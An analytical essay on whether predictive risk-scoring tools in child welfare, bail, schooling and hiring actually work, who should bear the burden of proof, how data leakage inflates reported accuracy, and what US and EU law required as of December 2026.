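Grimon and Mills tested the effect of giving child-welfare workers a predictive tool, in a trial in an American county with a sample of 4,681. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers reviewed new reports and decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe trials in advance, a score of 20 marked the 5% of children most likely to enter foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the tool, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it.

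In statewide hospital records, the rate of hospitalisation for injury was six percentage points lower among children whose team could see a score. That is a 29% reduction, which implies a rate of about 21% without the tool and 15% with it. The agency investigated the same share of families in both groups, about 30%. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were half as large with the tool, and workers no longer investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children.

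Workers did not achieve this by following the scores, since they investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before. Their notes suggest that the tool freed them from searching through a family's history, so they paid more attention to the new allegation, every child in the report and which adult had custody. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases.

Here, workers correctly identified some high-scoring children who would come to little harm, although Meehl and Dawes would not have expected overriding a score to help. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did at least as well as the tool would have done alone, though this estimate is imprecise. They think requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not help.

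The trial is the strongest result for the defenders in this field. It was randomised, registered in advance and run in a working agency, and it measured injuries as well as the agency's own decisions. But the effect is surprisingly large. The agency investigated about 30 of every 100 children with or without the tool, yet six fewer went to hospital with injuries when it used the tool. Suppose an investigation halves the risk for a child who would otherwise have a 40% chance of injury. Each such investigation prevents 0.2 injuries on average, so to prevent six, the agency would have had to redirect all 30 investigations to such children from children whom they would not have helped. The tool may have improved the investigations or the follow-up as well as the choice of families, but the true effect may also be smaller than the estimate.

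The trial also covered only one county, where workers had helped design the tool and were open to using it. Grimon and Mills disclose that they ran the trial as part of a research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who worked with her on the Allegheny tool. The result would be much more convincing if independent researchers replicated it in a second trial.

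Interest in these tools is growing. FREOPP, an American think tank, argues that agencies already have the data they need about children in danger but cannot use it quickly enough. It cites a 2026 brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families on opportunities to use predictive models in child protection.

### Why the effects differ so much

A tool's total effect is the number of people an agency treats differently because of it, multiplied by the average benefit of each change, and either number can be close to zero.

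Staff may disregard the tool. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a recommendation about which programme would most help each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, even though it estimated the effects of programmes, as Zezulka and Genin advise, and not only the risk of unemployment. Staff can also be unfair when they override a tool. Grimon and Mills cite research on bail in which judges were less lenient towards Black defendants when they overrode risk scores.

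Even if staff act on a score, the help they can offer may be scarce or weak. Wisconsin gave schools a list of pupils without guaranteeing tutors or counsellors for them. Chicago's READI programme reached men in great danger but did not clearly reduce serious violence. An advising scheme at Georgia State University that used student data had a better result, raising graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial tested the whole scheme, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from prediction and how much from extra attention.

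The same problem makes it hard to credit risk scores for successful reforms. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced risk assessment as part of its 2017 bail reform, but they warn that such falls are hard to separate from broader changes in how prosecutors and courts treat defendants. California's voters rejected a similar plan, and campaigners objected that the scores were inaccurate and biased.

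A score also adds little if staff already know what it shows. A counsellor in a small school probably knows which pupils have stopped coming to class. The child protection teams had to review unfamiliar families in minutes using several databases, so a summary of each family's past could save them a lot of work. This may explain why a score helped them even though it used only records they could already see.

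### Trials that would settle a case

A school district could test whether its dropout programme works by holding a lottery for places among the pupils its tool flags, since it has too few places for everyone. In the invented example, 28% of the flagged pupils with a place would drop out, compared with 35% of those without one. About 690 pupils in each group would usually be enough to detect that difference. Comparing whole districts would be much harder, because using the tool instead of random selection would lower the overall dropout rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%. That trial would need about 54,000 pupils in each group, and more if pupils in the same school tended to have similar outcomes.

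The lottery shows whether tutoring helps flagged pupils, but not whether the district needs the tool to find them. To test that, the district could draw up a second list using a simple rule based on, for example, last year's absences or the graduation rate of each pupil's school. Many pupils would be on both lists, so the district could focus on those on only one, holding one lottery for tutoring among pupils chosen only by the tool and another among those chosen only by the rule. If tutoring prevented just as many dropouts in the second group as in the first, the district could stop paying for the tool.

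Trials with judges or caseworkers can also underestimate a tool's effect if the same person decides some cases with a score and some without, because what they learn from the scores may influence their other decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to illustrate how such effects could distort a trial's results. Assigning whole courts or teams to use the tool avoids much of this problem, but the trial then needs many more courts or teams.

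A newer trial of the PSA in Utah may help separate the judge's contribution from the score's. *Triage Score* (2026) uses the trial's data to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and algorithms alone. The analysis also accounts for what police wrote in their affidavits about each arrest, which judges can read but most datasets leave out. The comparison still depends on assumptions about what defendants would have done if the decision had been different.

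For child protection, the most useful next step would be to repeat Grimon and Mills's trial in several other counties, again using hospital records to measure injuries. Some teams would see the score, others would see a one-page summary of the family's history without a score, and the rest would work as usual. If injuries fell as much with the summary as with the score, the benefit came from organising the records, and agencies could get it without predicting anything.

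## Who has to prove that a tool works

Trials like these take years, and agencies and employers often adopt tools without them, not knowing whether the tools work. Critics want to keep a tool out of use until its developer has justified it. Defenders object that this demands more of software than anyone has demanded of judges, caseworkers or interviewers.

### Illegitimate until justified

Wang and colleagues complain that campaigners, journalists and academics have had to show "again and again" that predictive tools fail. Oregon, for example, dropped a tool for screening families after critics published their findings about a similar one in Allegheny County. Wang and colleagues want the developer, or the agency that uses the tool, to justify it first. They argue that the public accepted these tools because of promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so if a tool falls short of those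 promises, the institution using it has no claim to the power it provides. Because all eight tools they examined had the same seven flaws, they expect new tools to have them too. They say developers who cannot answer the objections "should not be permitted to move forward".

They offer a rubric of 27 questions, with two to five for each flaw. Campaigners can use it to challenge a tool, journalists to investigate one and developers to check their own.

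An invented example in their paper shows the kinds of problems such questions might reveal. The state of "West Dakota" replaces its minimum driving age with a model meant to predict accidents. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers, even with 10% more of them on the road. But the training data include nobody under 16, and because accidents are rare, the developers trained the model to predict speeding offences instead. The safety gain is much smaller than promised. Officials could have discovered both problems with the training before launch by asking about the data. Other problems appear only later, such as teenagers driving less carefully because passing the assessment made them think they are safe.

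Whether any tool can pass depends on how strictly the rule is applied. On their website, Wang and colleagues call a tool illegitimate by default unless the developer justifies "how it avoids these flaws". No tool could avoid all of them, since the outcome a tool predicts rarely matches exactly the concept it stands for, and no adjustment can equalise every error rate between groups with different base rates. In the draft paper, they ask for a "substantive justification" on each point, which the developer of a good tool could provide. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they argue instead that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", a charge that a vendor could escape by promising less.

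### The complaint about a double standard

The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), an essay by Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, argues that governments already run on "human algorithms", the habits of thought and shared procedures that people follow. These are also complex, opaque and prone to bias. People can keep only a handful of facts in mind at once, and group discussion can lead to bad decisions. Delays also do harm, and in early 2022 the American tax authority estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from 2021 to process. Coglianese and Lai conclude that officials need only compare software with the imperfect process they have, not guarantee that it will be perfect.

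Yet they put the burden of proof on the agency. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, a longer article from the same year, Coglianese and Lai want officials to consider, case by case, whether a tool would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". Inzlicht also accepts that institutions must test tools rigorously to make sure they improve on current practice. The two sides therefore disagree more about what the evidence must show than about who must provide it. For example, a child protection tool that reduced injuries but gave families no way to correct their records would meet the defenders' standard but not the critics'.

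The fairness textbook that Narayanan helped write rejects comparing software with a lone human decision-maker. Its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that companies and agencies rarely let one person decide about hiring, credit or admissions as they see fit. They set rules, give reasons and allow appeals because individuals are biased and hard to understand. Software that takes over this work should therefore meet the same obligations.

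This is a good answer to the claim that nobody holds human decisions to any standard. But giving reasons and hearing appeals do not show that decisions are accurate. In the chapter's own example, a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. He could apply his rule consistently, explain it and hear appeals, and still choose slow runners. Institutions seldom check whether their interviewers or judges predict any better than he does. Wang and colleagues concede that governments rarely evaluate ordinary rules either, because evaluation is slow and expensive.

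The defenders are therefore right that the standards have been unequal. The remedy is to test both methods, which a direct comparison does anyway. The New York bail study, for example, measured the judges' performance as well as the algorithm's. There are still good reasons for the developer to pay for the test. It has the software and often the records, and it profits from the sale.

### How much proof the stakes require

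Suppose an agency thinks there is a probability q that an untested tool is better than its current practice. If the tool is better, the agency gains a benefit G. If it is worse, people suffer a harm L. Using it without a test makes sense only if:

q > L ÷ (G + L)

A good list of students to tutor might prevent five more dropouts than the counsellors' list, and a bad one might prevent five fewer. The benefit and harm are equal, so the agency needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure that the tool is good. If a court considers the harm from a bad detention tool to be nine times the benefit from a good one, it needs to be 90% sure.

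Nobody knows what share of new tools are better than current practice. The tutoring decision is therefore close, and the price of the software could settle it. A court should not detain people on the basis of an untested score, because confidence that the score is better than current practice would be far below 90%.

The critics vary the standard partly because people have more choice in some settings than in others. A job applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but a defendant faces a single court. Wang and colleagues note that some private tests, such as the SAT for university admission, also leave people no alternative. Mistaken detentions are also harder to discover, because a jailed defendant cannot prove that he would have come back to court.

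The difference between offering help and imposing a burden is not always clear. For example, a court could use a score only to release people whom a judge would otherwise have jailed. Nobody new would be detained, but the score's mistakes would harm the victims of crimes committed by people it helped release. The standard of proof should therefore depend on whom the tool would make worse off than they are under current practice, and by how much.

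A strict ban on unproven tools would also prevent some of the research needed to prove them. The trial in which children's injuries fell was possible only because an agency let staff use an unproven tool. Regulators could allow a limited trial if the agency sets an end date and a standard for success in advance. If the tool does badly, the agency should abandon it, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model after a three-month trial.

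### Data leakage and the civil war forecasts

A developer usually tests a model on past records held back from training. The result can be badly wrong even if the developer is honest. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews that had found data leakage, the same fault as in the Georgia re-arrest contest, in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. The true number is probably higher, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

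| Error | Example from the survey | Why it inflates accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An input gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it | Doctors have already made the diagnosis |
| The same people are in training and testing | Predicting gene mutations from several images of each patient | The model can recognise patients it has seen before |
| Hard cases are missing from the test | Predicting autism without the borderline cases | Only the easier cases remain |

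The last error, leaving out borderline cases, can make a tool look much more accurate than it is. If 40% of cases are borderline, and a tool is right about 60% of those and 95% of the clear ones, its overall accuracy is 81%. A test that leaves out the borderline cases would put it at 95%.

Kapoor and Narayanan then rechecked research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, an old and simple method for predicting yes/no outcomes. Some papers reported almost perfect forecasts. They found 124 papers in a search, 12 of which predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their data and code. Four of the 12 contained errors, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

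Three of the errors involved missing data. Suppose a table has a row for each country in each year, and some rows lack a figure for national income. Researchers often fill such gaps with estimates based on the other rows. If they do this before setting aside the test rows, and the program doing the estimating uses data on where wars broke out, it may give a country at war an income typical of such countries. The estimate then partly reveals whether there was a war, and a flexible model can learn to use that information, so it appears to predict wars. The information isn't available in real use, because nobody knows where next year's wars will be.

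One paper had filled in missing values in its training and test data together, and two had misused a dataset with missing values already filled in. The fourth used inputs that were close proxies for civil war. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than regression in three of the papers. In the remaining paper, their AUC lead over regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

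Small test samples caused further uncertainty. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without checking whether luck could explain the difference. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.66 to 0.95. That range runs from slightly below the PSA's accuracy in New Mexico to nearly perfect.

Four papers about countries cannot show how often companies make the same mistakes when predicting what people will do. Kapoor and Narayanan are also leading critics of predictive AI, though they published their code and data so that others could check their reanalysis. Most important for buyers, nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers, because outsiders needed the data and code, which vendors rarely share.

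### Other ways to get a flattering figure

Even a test without leakage may cover only people from the same place and period as the training data. Wang and colleagues report that developers built and checked the Ohio Risk Assessment System on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, but courts across the United States use it. They also quote the lender Upstart's warning that there is "no assurance" its models will stay accurate in a bad economy. The AUC of Epic's sepsis tool fell from at least 0.76 to 0.63 when outsiders tested it at another hospital.

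The choice of target can also make a tool look better. The 2025 study *Measurement as Bricolage* explains that data scientists build targets from whatever outcomes are readily available. A developer with several possible targets may be tempted to choose the one its model predicts best.

The company EAB sells universities a tool called Navigate, which predicts different outcomes at different universities. At one university it may predict who will still be enrolled next autumn, and at another who will graduate within four years. If 90% of students return next autumn but only 50% graduate in four years, a program that predicts success for everyone would be 90% accurate on the first outcome and 50% accurate on the second. A vendor could quote the 90% in an advertisement about graduation.

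Companies often keep their formulas and data secret, which stops outsiders from checking for leakage. But an independent researcher can test a tool's accuracy without the formula by receiving its scores before anyone knows the outcomes, because those outcomes can't leak into scores that already exist. The researcher would also need to know when the tool produced each score, to catch late alerts like those from Epic's sepsis tool. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse this kind of test. It is a bigger obstacle to appeals, because a person who disputes a score needs to know what went into it.

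### What adequate proof contains

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose that agencies start with validity by asking whether prediction suits the task and whether the data are good enough. A tool that passes this stage needs five kinds of evidence, and the standard for each should rise with the stakes.

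| Evidence | To offer tutoring | To detain a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A stated target | The exact definition of dropping out | The exact offence or missed hearing, and how arrests may differ from crimes |
| A simple benchmark | Last year's absences | Age and past missed court dates, as well as judges' own decisions |
| Later data from the place of use | One year's results, which the school can collect while using the tool | Results from the same court before any judge sees a score |
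| Independent access | The district checks scores against its own records | Outside researchers receive the scores, outcomes, code and training data |
| Outcomes after deployment | A lottery for places, to see if tutoring works | A randomised trial that counts crimes, missed hearings, and jobs and homes lost in jail |

A tutoring tool could go into use before all the evidence is available, as long as the district will stop using it if the results are poor. For a detention tool, all the evidence except the last item should come before use, and the trial should start with decisions that a judge can quickly reverse.

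Buyers could insist on access before signing a contract. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recommend that public contracts guarantee documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing. They also want agencies to be able to drop a product without losing essential data.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) gives scientists a 32-item checklist for reporting this kind of research, agreed by 19 researchers from several fields. Scientists who use it have to state which population their claim covers, which cases they excluded and why, how much data was missing, how they prevented leakage and how uncertain their results are.

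The REFORMS checklist covers scientific papers but not commercial prediction. Kapoor and colleagues reason that a company can often see whether its predictions come true, which is a better test than a checklist. This holds for a social media platform that predicts millions of ad clicks every day, but much less for hiring or detention, where no one can see how rejected applicants would have performed or what jailed defendants would have done if released. It would help if vendors of those tools completed the checklist too, though Kapoor and Narayanan warn that wrong answers on a similar form could give false assurance unless reviewers can run the code.

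### What the law demands in December 2026

**Advertising claims in the United States.** The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which requires companies to have evidence for factual claims about their products. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission said testing had shown 53% accuracy on general text. The same rule would apply to a vendor that claimed to identify good employees with 90% accuracy. A vendor that promises only "smarter hiring" has little to prove, because the rule covers only factual claims. Vendors also don't need the Commission's approval before they start selling.

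New York City requires bias audits for certain automated hiring tools, as Ragnedda and Ruiu note. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects or highly rates people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not require anyone to test whether the tool works, although a discrimination lawsuit such as the Workday case could force a company to produce evidence about that.

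**Predicting crime in the European Union.** Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover software that scores places, as Geolitica's did. The ban does not depend on accuracy, so it would prohibit an accurate system based solely on profiling and could allow an inaccurate one that supports a human assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, reports that they reversed nothing already in force, so the ban still applies.

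**High-risk systems in the European Union.** The AI Act's other duties, which cover many systems used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and courts, come closest to requiring evidence that a tool works. The 2024 text requires developers to test a system against measures chosen in advance, use data suited to where it will operate, state its accuracy in the instructions and monitor it after sale. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and developers don't have to beat a simple benchmark or show that using the system improves people's lives. For most of these uses, developers carry out the required assessment themselves.

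Certain organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the risks to people's rights and set up ways to correct mistakes. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages them to involve the people affected only "where appropriate". They also warn that auditors who start after an institution has chosen a system's objective may approve an unfair policy, such as Optum's use of cost as a proxy for medical need.

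These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Developers of stand-alone hiring tools therefore have until December 2027 to meet the Act's testing requirements.
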